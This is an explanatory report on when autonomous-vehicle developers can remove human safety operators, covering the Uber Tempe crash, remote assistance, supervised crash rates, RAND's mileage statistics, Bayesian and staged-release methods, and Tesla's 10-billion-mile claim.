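# Removing human supervisors from autonomous vehicles and home robots: mileage, coverage and edge cases

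## What a human safety operator does and what it means to remove one

An autonomous vehicle has an automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, that steers, brakes, monitors the road and responds to what happens on it. While the software still makes mistakes, developers test these vehicles on public roads with safety operators, who sit in the vehicle or watch it and take over when the system errs. Some companies have since removed the operator. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, February 2026) reported that Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the industry, had several thousand robotaxis and operated in ten US metropolitan areas. Makers of household robots that rely on remote operators must also decide whether to remove them.

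Before a company removes the operator, it needs reason to believe that the system can cope alone. Much of its evidence comes from miles driven with an operator present, and what it can conclude from those miles depends on what the operator was doing.

### The operator's tasks and the Tempe crash

Like a driver, a safety operator watches the road, but also has to watch the machine and predict what it will do, such as whether it has detected the cyclist ahead and whether it will brake. The operator must judge how long to wait to find out, because taking over too early spoils the test and taking over too late is useless.

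Uber's self-driving unit required its operators to monitor the surroundings and the system, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take control in an emergency, and log unusual events on a tablet. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test vehicles, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

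Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not accounted for people who cross outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that the car was on course to hit her, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The design relied on the operator to act during that second, but did not alert her when it began.

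The safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for five of the six seconds before the impact. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The agency found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber. She had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. On her previous pass that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch where the crash later happened, without incident. People monitor a machine less well when it seldom fails, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency, so supervision tends to get worse as the system improves. Uber had also weakened the other safeguards. Five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per vehicle to one. Its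 supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, and its system switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Forms of supervision

An operator at the wheel can reach every control. A monitor in the passenger seat sees the same road but has no wheel or pedals, and can at most warn a driver or press a stop button if the company has fitted one. When Uber resumed testing, it put the second operator in this seat, so the operator at the wheel only had to watch and take over when needed.

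Supervisors can also watch from a car that follows the vehicle, where they can act on it only through a radio link. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* repeats a press report that Tesla appeared to use such cars in Austin after announcing rides with no monitor on board.

A remote operator may also drive the vehicle, steering and braking over a mobile network from a desk with a screen. The main hazard is delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 45 mph, a car travels about six metres in that time. Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote driving more broadly, to include monitoring a vehicle from afar in order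 to make immediate, safety-critical interventions.

Other remote operators only advise. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists Waymo and Amazon's Zoox among the firms that chose this arrangement. The following account of Waymo's system relies on the company's own statements. A vehicle in an unusual situation can send a request to an agent, who looks at the camera feeds and answers a question or proposes a path. The software keeps driving and may reject the advice. *Advice not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, and a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to Waymo's US centres and 250 to those abroad. In The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle. *Ingen vill berätta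 hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, from the Swedish trade outlet etn.se, adds that Waymo has never used remote driving outside training, and that in most cases the vehicle resolves the problem before the agent replies.

A remote adviser could not have helped in Tempe, because the software's first sign of a collision came 1.2 seconds before impact and a typical exchange with a Waymo agent lasts several seconds. Remote advice gets a stuck vehicle moving again, but it does not replace the emergency takeover that a company gives up when it removes the safety operator.

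"Driverless" ordinarily means only that nobody in the vehicle can take over, so a company that uses the word may still rely on a following car, a remote driver or a remote adviser. Nobody on board can take over the driving if the vehicle has no steering wheel. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 US regulators cleared Zoox to charge for rides in such vehicles, up to 2,500 of them over two years. Zoox still has remote staff, as do all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in.

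In this report, a supervised mile is one that the system drives while a person stands ready to intervene. A driverless mile is one with no person in the vehicle able to take over, which companies also call "rider-only" or "unsupervised". A mile driven with an empty driver's seat and an alert crew in the car behind is both, and companies' totals rarely show how many of these miles they include.

### What the system must then do alone

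Engineers design an automated driving system for specific roads, places, times, speeds and weather, which together make up its operational design domain, or ODD. In Tempe, Uber's ODD covered mapped routes other than highways, at speeds up to 45 mph, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to enforce the weather limit. Without an operator, the system itself must detect when rain has become too heavy, which is harder than checking its position against a map.

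Removing the operator also means that the system must be able to bring itself to a stop when it reaches its limits. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation and defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. If an operator is aboard, the system can instead sound an alert and hand over control.

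Stopping can itself be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it. Under the assumptions used, this was unsafe. A vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings can reach a minimal risk condition only by luck.

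Brettin and colleagues also describe a risk of relying on remote help. Suppose a vehicle reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (ODD), and the connection fails while a remote operator is guiding it through. The operator can no longer steer, and the automated system was not designed for the site, so neither can be relied on to bring the vehicle to a proper stop. Brettin and colleagues would permit remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out a suitable stopping manoeuvre unaided. Several companies told the senator's office that their vehicles seek a minimal risk condition when the link drops or lags, typically by pulling off the road, but this requires a vehicle that can pull off the road without remote advice.

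### Three uses of accumulated miles

Companies report miles as a single total but use them for three purposes, and a mile that helps with one may be nearly useless for another.

Each mile driven adds to the recordings of traffic that engineers use to train machine-learning models. Engineers want variety, since one recording of a mattress sliding off a truck is as useful as a great many of an empty road. They can choose which recordings to use, and it hardly matters whether a person or the software was driving.

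Miles are also evidence of a failure rate, such as crashes per million miles, which can be compared with the rate among human drivers. Choosing the miles freely makes this rate unreliable, because the sample has to resemble the driving that the service will actually do. The software also has to stay much the same while the miles are counted. Repairing a fault improves the system, but the miles driven before the repair are then evidence about the old version.

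Finally, driving more miles gives developers a chance to encounter situations they did not foresee. An edge case is a rare situation that the system may handle badly because it seldom or never came up in development. Each edge case is rare, but there are so many that together they are common, and engineers call the whole collection the long tail. Repeating the same route reveals little of it. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven its 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each pass was a full loop. If a situation occurs at random once in a million miles on average, the chance of never encountering it in 560,000 miles is e<sup>−0.56</sup>, or 57 per cent.

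Encountering a situation does not ensure that the software can handle it. Uber's operators had occasionally come across pedestrians crossing mid-block, and their training covered it, but the software was not prepared for jaywalkers.

### What a supervised crash rate measures

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each drive ten million miles with an operator at the wheel. A "dangerous error" is one that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in.

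| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the operator catches | 990 | 90 |
| Crashes with an operator | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes without an operator | 1,000 | 100 |

Suppose systems A and B each crash once per million miles under supervision. A's operators catch 99 per cent of its dangerous errors, while B's have grown complacent and catch 90 per cent. Without operators, A would crash 100 times per million miles and B 10 times, so B is much the better system despite the identical records. If a system makes *e* dangerous errors per mile and its operator catches a share *c* of them, the supervised crash rate is *e*(1 − *c*), plus any crashes the operator causes. (One of Uber's operators swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.) The driverless crash rate is *e*, which cannot be calculated from the supervised crash record without also knowing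 *c*.

Counting interventions as well as crashes recovers some of the missing information, since each takeover may have prevented a crash. But operators also take over when the system would have managed, and no one can observe what would have happened without the takeover. If A's operators intervened 3,000 times and B's more relaxed operators 150 times, the counts would make B look twenty times better when it is actually ten times better. Analysts can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate which ones prevented a crash, but the estimate is only as good as the simulation. Uber relied on the operator's own judgement, asking her to press one of two icons within ten seconds to mark the takeover as hazardous or not.

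The number of interventions also depends on the operators' instructions. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, and a company that tells its operators to act on the first doubt will record far more interventions with the same software. The worst flaw is that the count misses any error the operator misses, and if the road happens to be empty, no crash reveals the error either. In Tempe, the operator re-engaged the system about nineteen minutes before the crash and did not intervene until 0.02 seconds before impact.

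### Three kinds of release criterion

Companies and regulators have three broad ways of deciding when to remove the operator. One is a data-count criterion, which permits removal once the developer has gathered a set number of miles, hours or training examples. Anyone can check whether it has been met, but a million miles around one loop in Tempe would satisfy it as well as a million spread across a country. Miles on which an operator regularly corrected the system would also count.

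A coverage criterion measures the share of the conditions the system will face, or of their combinations, that somebody has tested. These conditions include night, rain, roundabouts and people crossing mid-block. Uber could have caught its fault this way, by checking the software against the hazards in its own operator training. But the number of combinations grows quickly (ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049), and a list of conditions contains only what its compilers thought of.

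The remaining approach is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers break the overall claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. That evidence can include mileage and coverage, as well as things neither captures, such as how the vehicle stops when its connection fails. A safety case has no threshold that an outsider can easily check, so much depends on who reviews the argument and whether they are free to reject it.

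## RAND's calculation of how many miles would prove safety

Under one possible data-count criterion, the safety operator would stay until the fleet had driven enough miles to prove that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. In *Driving to Safety*, published in April 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, calculated how many miles that would take. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had the most experience at the time. Its 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none deaths. Other researchers had already compared this record with human driving and found that Google's cars seemed to have fewer minor crashes, but that 1.3 million miles was too short a distance for any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

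Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States as their benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### Miles without a failure

The easiest fleet to analyse is one that has had no failures. A failure is a death, an injury or a crash, depending on the benchmark. If the true failure rate is *F* per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − *F*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a very small *F*, this is almost exactly e<sup>−*Fn*</sup>. The chance shrinks as *n* grows, so a fleet with a high failure rate is unlikely to drive many miles without a failure.

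To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is no higher than *F*, the developer must drive so far that a fleet failing at rate *F* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record. Setting e<sup>−*Fn*</sup> equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

For 95 per cent confidence, dividing −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. In each case, the fleet must drive about three times the average distance between such events for human drivers.

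Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any known at the time, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year. It would reach the mileage required for the crash rate in one month, for the injury rate in two months and for the death rate in 12.5 years. Companies now run much larger fleets, and 3,000 cars at the same pace would cover the 275 million miles required for the death rate in five months.

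The 95 per cent confidence level means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Even a fleet that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore present the figure as a lower bound. The distance falls to 64 million miles at 50 per cent confidence, which they note that carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to about 420 million at 99 per cent.

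### Why a 20 per cent improvement takes billions of miles

Any large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, and the developer must then compare the fleet's death count with the number expected from human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, at 0.872 per 100 million miles, it would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, compared with 3 for human drivers. Chance easily shifts such small counts by one or two, so nobody could tell the two apart.

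When rare events occur independently and average *m*, the actual count typically differs from the average by about √*m*. The gap between the average number of deaths for human drivers and for the fleet grows in proportion to the miles driven, while the random variation grows only with their square root, so the gap eventually becomes detectable. At 5 billion miles, the averages are 54 deaths for human drivers and 43 for the fleet. The fleet's count typically varies by √43, or about 6.6. The gap of 11 is about 1.645 times that, the multiple required for 95 per cent confidence.

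Even then the developer has only an even chance of success, since the fleet's count will come out above its own average about half the time. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test. Raising the power to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles, over which the averages are 124 and 99. (Tesla's target of ten billion miles is close to this figure.) The formula is:

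*n* = λ × [(*z*<sub>C</sub> + *z*<sub>P</sub>) / (*H* − λ)]²

Here *H* is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. The value of *z*<sub>C</sub> is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, and *z*<sub>P</sub> is 0.842 for 80 per cent power or zero for 50 per cent. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the miles. Demonstrating an improvement of only 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

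| 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20 per cent improvement, with 80 per cent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

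Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths.

The formula understates the miles that very safe fleets need, because it relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend only when the expected number of failures exceeds 30. For a fleet with a death rate 90 per cent below the human one, it gives 70 million miles, over which the fleet would cause less than a tenth of a death on average. That figure must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The error does not affect the 20 per cent case.

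### Whose figure is whose

The journal *Transportation Research Part A* published a revised version later in 2016, with the same figures as the RAND report. Both versions contain the 5 billion and 11 billion mile figures, but only the 11 billion appears in the summary table. The 5 billion figure gives even odds of success. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) quotes it as 4.97 billion.

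RAND's press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), went further than the report. It quotes Paddock saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. This is true of deaths, but by her table, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The blog Driverless Future gives 291 million miles instead of 275 million because it uses 2015 data and counts fatal crashes rather than deaths. In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, recalls RAND's result as "hundreds of millions to a billion miles" for a 10 per cent improvement. That range fits the results of RAND's formula for crashes (293 million miles) and injuries (723 million), but not for deaths (51 billion).

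### What the calculation assumes

Kalra and Paddock assume that failures are independent, that the system does not change while the miles accumulate, and that the test miles resemble the driving the vehicles will do later. A software update or a move to a new city makes all three assumptions less likely to hold.

Independence is doubtful because every car in a fleet runs the same program. An update can install a fault in all of them overnight, and several crashes may follow before anyone finds the cause. In a new city, a confusing junction can cause one car after another to fail. Suppose deaths came in groups of three, because a fault usually caused three deaths before the company grounded the fleet. A fleet with the human death rate would then go three times as far between groups, and the failure-free distance required would rise from 275 million to about 825 million miles. Zhao and colleagues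 accept independence as a first approximation and plan to study how far correlated failures undermine it. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, as Driverless Future does, removes one obvious source of dependence, since a single crash can kill several people.

The assumption of an unchanged system fails with the first update. On a strict reading, the mileage count then restarts at zero, so a company that updates its software every month would have to drive 275 million miles a month. Templeton concluded that no version would last long enough for such a test until fleets became massive. In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock added that improvements made during testing may require even more miles. A company could still count the old miles if it knew that each version was at least as good as the one before, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the failure rate can fall over several years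 even if some updates make the system worse. A forecast based on the trend would miss a bad update until the next failure. Moving to a new city also changes the number of failures per mile, even though the code stays the same or nearly the same.

In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock also explain what would make test miles representative. If 10 per cent of human miles are in snow, 10 per cent of the test miles must be too. Thomas (2016) made the same point in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, on an engineers' mailing list, within a week of the report's publication, after a colleague read the crash figure off RAND's graph as roughly a million miles.

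Even a sample with the right mix of driving conditions provides little evidence about the less common ones. If a tenth of 275 million miles were in snow, driving those 27.5 million miles with no deaths would show only that the death rate in snow is below 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the overall human average. An update need not change the mix of miles unless it lets the vehicles drive on new roads or in new weather, but expanding to a new city nearly always changes it. A developer can also improve its record by choosing safer roads. Driverless Future notes that interstate highways carried about a quarter of US traffic in 2015 but had only about 12 per cent of the fatal accidents.

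Supervised miles put an upper bound only on the combined death rate of the system and its operators. If the operators catch 99 per cent of potentially fatal errors, 275 million miles without a death would be compatible with a system that, unsupervised, is up to a hundred times as deadly as human drivers.

The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. One study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that a quarter of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported, which would raise the human rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the benchmark as known, and say that allowing for its uncertainty would require even more miles. The average may also be the wrong standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle that only matches it would be less safe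 than a sober driver (Goodall, 2021).

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

RAND's formula leaves out any evidence gathered before the first mile, so a company that has simulated billions of miles and verified its emergency braking must drive as far as one that has done neither. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. An assessor uses it to estimate how probable different failure rates are before the test. These probabilities are called the prior, and the test results then raise or lower them.

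The usual method needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for so detailed an opinion. When a fleet has had few deaths or none, the probabilities an assessor makes up can determine the result. A group centred on City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what he or she can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues then find the prior that fits this statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

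For a fleet without a death, the least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability on a system exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and 10 per cent on one just worse than human drivers. A much worse system would soon cause a death. The odds in favour of the safe system are therefore 9 to 1 before the test. The safe system has a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the other has a 47 per cent chance. A clean record over that distance is 2.1 times as likely from the safe system, so it raises the odds to 19 to 1, or a 95 per cent probability that the system is the safe one. The 69 million miles are a quarter of the distance in the RAND calculation.

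With θ for the prior confidence and *F*<sub>0</sub> for the death rate of the safe system, the distance is:

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>)

An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles. The formula gives 273 million miles for an assessor who starts at 50 per cent, almost the same as RAND's figure, and zero for one who starts at 95 per cent, who already has the required confidence. The saving in the example therefore comes from the prior, since the 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent.

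Much therefore depends on whether anyone can justify being 90 per cent sure, before a public test, that a car is "100 times safer than a human driver", which is a strong claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a separate safety system that performs a simple action, such as stopping the car, and does not use machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off, was a similar system. But Zhao and colleagues admit that how to support such strong priors still needs investigation.

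The method also requires far more miles once somebody has died. For the human benchmark and the same 90 per cent prior, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 69 million after none. The assessor has said only that the system is *at least* 100 times safer, so after a death the least favourable reading puts the 90 per cent on an almost perfect system, which would be very unlikely to have killed anyone. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the lowest death rate that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10<sup>15</sup> miles.

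They also work out how far a clean record still counts after an update or a move. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, B must drive another 19 million miles without a death, and if 80 per cent sure, another 170 million. The same numbers apply to a move to a second city. The 170 million is more than A needed because the assessor was 90 per cent confident in A from its own record, but knows B only by comparison with A. With monthly updates, even 19 million miles each time would be a heavy burden, so a company's case for using its old mileage depends on how well it can show that an update did no harm.

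### Releasing a few vehicles at a time

Templeton objects that RAND's standard is wrong for a release decision. Nobody proves that a new human driver is safer than average. Teenagers crash more than experienced drivers, but they get a licence after a basic test and lose it if their record is bad enough. Templeton proposes that developers use track tests, supervised driving and simulation until they are convinced that a trial without operators is reasonable. They would then release some vehicles and watch them closely. If the incident rate suggested that the vehicles fell short of the safety goal, the developers would restrict where they drive or put the operators back. They would act soonest when the record was worst. Miles without incident would steadily reduce the chance that the vehicles are dangerous, even if they never amounted to proof.

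This is a strong argument against using 275 million miles as an entry requirement, and a simple calculation supports it. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause about two deaths on average in its first 20 million miles. A fleet that matched human drivers would have only a 2 per cent chance of causing two or more, so a company that withdrew its vehicles after two deaths in that distance would seldom withdraw a good system. Withdrawal works much less well for a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers. Over 275 million miles, such a fleet would cause 6 deaths on average, against 3 for human drivers. At least 7 deaths would be needed to rule out bad luck at the 95 per cent level, and the fleet would have about a 40 per cent chance of reaching that number. Withdrawal therefore limits the harm from very bad systems but is slow to detect moderately bad ones, and in both cases people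 die before there is enough evidence to act.

Driverless Future proposes tracking minor crashes instead. A car that is good at avoiding minor crashes is probably good at avoiding fatal ones, and minor crashes are frequent enough to measure early. A company can also take a defective fleet off the road at once, which the maker of a faulty bicycle cannot do. Larger fleets have made it practical to compare minor crashes, as Waymo's crash studies show. But the link between minor and fatal crashes comes from human drivers, whose drinking or inattention leads to both. A fault like the one in Tempe could kill a pedestrian without first causing a series of minor crashes.

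Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give a mathematical basis for staged release in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They ask how likely the fleet is to complete a given amount of further driving without a mishap, which could be a death or any serious accident, rather than trying to estimate the failure rate. The assessor supplies one number, *P*, the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The method assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

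Suppose that *P*, the probability that the system has no fault, is 82 per cent before a trial. The fleet finishes the trial without a mishap, and the company wants to drive the same distance again. In the worst case, a faulty system had a 47.5 per cent chance of getting through the trial without a mishap. The trial would probably have exposed a more serious fault, and a milder one would be less likely to cause a mishap on the second drive. After the clean trial, the probability that the system has no fault rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475), or 90.6 per cent. The chance of a clean second drive is then 90.6 per cent plus 47.5 per cent of the remaining 9.4, or 95 per cent. For any *P*, the worst-case chance of a clean second drive of equal length is 2√*P* / (1 + √*P*).

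The distance itself has dropped out. Only the ratio of future to past driving matters, as Bishop and colleagues show for a range of cases:

| Further driving, as a multiple of past driving | Prior needed for 95 per cent confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 82 per cent |
| 5 | 92 per cent |
| 10 | 93 per cent |
| 100 | 95 per cent |

A sceptic who initially gives the system even odds of being safe can approve further driving equal to a fifth of the trial's mileage. To approve a hundred times the trial's mileage, the assessor must have been about 95 per cent sure from the start, and the trial adds almost nothing to that confidence. A company that goes from a small pilot to a nationwide service in one step is therefore relying on its prior belief that the system is safe, however many miles the pilot covered.

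Bishop and colleagues give an example for road vehicles. The decision maker is 80 per cent confident that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres, which is low enough to treat as zero during a short trial. They will accept a 10 per cent risk of a mishap at each stage. (The paper prints 90 per cent, which is a slip for 10.) Under these assumptions, each stage can include up to three times as much driving as the fleet has already done. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. The fleet has then accumulated 13 vehicle-months, which allows another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

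Expanding the fleet uses up the allowance quickly. In another example, five vehicles run for two years and are then allowed five times as much further driving, enough for ten years. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the allowance never falls below about 15 months. A regulator could use this method to limit how fast a fleet expands.

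Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the method has narrow limits. A single mishap destroys the confidence, so the method suits the first months of a road service, or a few vehicles in a mine or factory, but not a fleet large enough that some accidents are inevitable. Updates need separate evidence that they did no harm, and a summer of driving is not enough evidence to support a winter service. The prior also needs justification, and nobody can credibly claim a high probability that a system driving in city traffic has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues propose using a very low failure rate in place of zero, as in the example with nine cars, but the approximation holds for only about the first 100 vehicle-months.

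### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence came in. They expected some uncertainty to remain at release and did not conclude that companies should wait until their vehicles had driven billions of miles. Kalra later argued that too much caution also harms people. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model to compare the long-run effects of release policies, in which small early risks can lead to larger gains later. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports the main finding that releasing vehicles when they are just better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

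The reasoning holds only if the vehicles are already safer than the drivers they replace and releasing them does not slow their improvement. In that case, each year of waiting leads to deaths that the vehicles would have prevented. If vehicles 10 per cent safer than human drivers took over a tenth of the roughly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, they would prevent about 330 deaths annually. That number would grow as the vehicles improved, and it would grow faster if driving more miles helped them improve.

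The first premise is the weak point. By RAND's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles to show that a fleet's death rate was 10 per cent below the human rate, so a government could not know whether it was releasing a slightly better vehicle or a slightly worse one. On the same assumptions, vehicles 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 330 extra deaths a year. A defender of early release can answer that governments often act on the balance of probabilities, and that waiting is also a decision with uncertain harms. This answer is more persuasive when the first fleet is small, because a mistake would then kill few people and the company could still withdraw the vehicles.

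The argument also supports releasing the vehicles more clearly than it supports removing their operators. Engineers can learn much the same lessons from a supervised car, which records the same traffic. Removing the operator mainly makes the service cheaper to expand. Saving the hundreds of thousands of lives depends on that expansion, since a few hundred supervised cars replace very little human driving.

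## Tesla's target of ten billion miles

Tesla, the American carmaker run by Elon Musk, sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the customer must watch it and take over when it makes a mistake, so every customer acts as an untrained safety operator. Since June 2025 Tesla has also run a taxi service, Robotaxi, on related software. On 8 January 2026 Musk wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, he estimated in his 2016 "Master Plan, Part Deux" that worldwide regulatory approval would require around 6 billion miles.

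In 2016 Musk was guessing how much driving regulators would want to see. His 2026 figure was a guess at how much driving the software would have to learn from, and he gave no calculation for it. RAND's similar figure of 11 billion miles is the distance needed to measure a death rate, not to train software.

### The case for a very large fleet

Musk was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and the carmaker Rivian, who had argued that rivals could not catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited road testing. Beisel's argument is strong as a claim about training. Suppose a situation, such as a loose horse on a city street, arises once in 10 million miles on average. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year would encounter it about once a decade. FSD's total rose from 7 billion miles in early January to 10 billion around 4 May, or about 25 million miles a day, so Tesla's customers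 would encounter it two or three times a day. Over 10 billion miles they would encounter it about a thousand times, which would give Tesla enough recordings to train on and leave some for testing. A situation that arises once in a billion miles would produce about ten recordings.

Simulation can turn one recording into thousands of variants, but someone has to record the situation or think of it first. Customers drive where they need to go, in whatever weather, so they reach places that no test planner would have picked. When a customer takes over from the software, the recording shows what the software was doing and what the customer did instead. Musk has said of Nvidia's competing system, Alpamayo, that reaching 99 per cent is easy and the long tail after that is "super hard".

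The argument supports having a large fleet, but it doesn't justify choosing 10 billion miles over 5 billion or 50 billion. The software may also learn from only some of those miles, because engineers can use a rare event only if the car or its driver flags it and the recording reaches them. Robotaxis drive mostly on inner-city roads, which, according to Teslarati, accounted for just over 2.5 billion of the nearly 7 billion miles driven with FSD by the end of 2025.

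Waymo's experience suggests that not every driverless service needs ten billion miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts Waymo's total at over 200 million autonomous miles in August 2026, about a fiftieth of Musk's target. By then Waymo had been carrying passengers without safety operators for years. Musk may have meant customers' own cars driving themselves on any road, which is more ambitious than a taxi service in selected cities. But he did not draw that distinction, and Tesla was about to remove human supervisors from a taxi service.

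### Release before the target

Robotaxi began in Austin, Texas, with ten to twelve cars, each with a monitor in the front passenger seat. On 22 January 2026, two weeks after Musk's statement, Tesla began offering the public rides with no monitor on board, though another vehicle followed some of the cars. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* describes the use of a second vehicle as an intermediate step, in which Tesla moved its supervisors out of the robotaxi before withdrawing them. If FSD was adding 25 million miles a day, its total on 22 January was about 7.5 billion miles, a quarter short of the target.

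The 10 billion miles were probably never a condition for removing the monitors in Austin, though Tesla may have set that condition and not kept to it. The service covered only part of one city, and a developer can reasonably argue that a small area has fewer edge cases than a whole country and so needs less data. But then Tesla must have used some other criterion to decide that Austin was ready, and that criterion can't be inferred from Musk's figure.

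At first the change affected few cars. When Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston in the spring, Electrek reported that the vast majority of its Austin cars still carried monitors. By then the Austin service area had grown from 20 to about 245 square miles over nearly a year. When FSD passed 10 billion miles, Hawkins (2026) wrote in *Tesla hits Musk’s threshold for ‘safe unsupervised’ driving* that Musk had implied Tesla would then turn on unsupervised driving for all its customers. But Hawkins counted five driverless cars in Dallas and six in Houston, and a version of FSD that Tesla released in September still left customers responsible for the driving.

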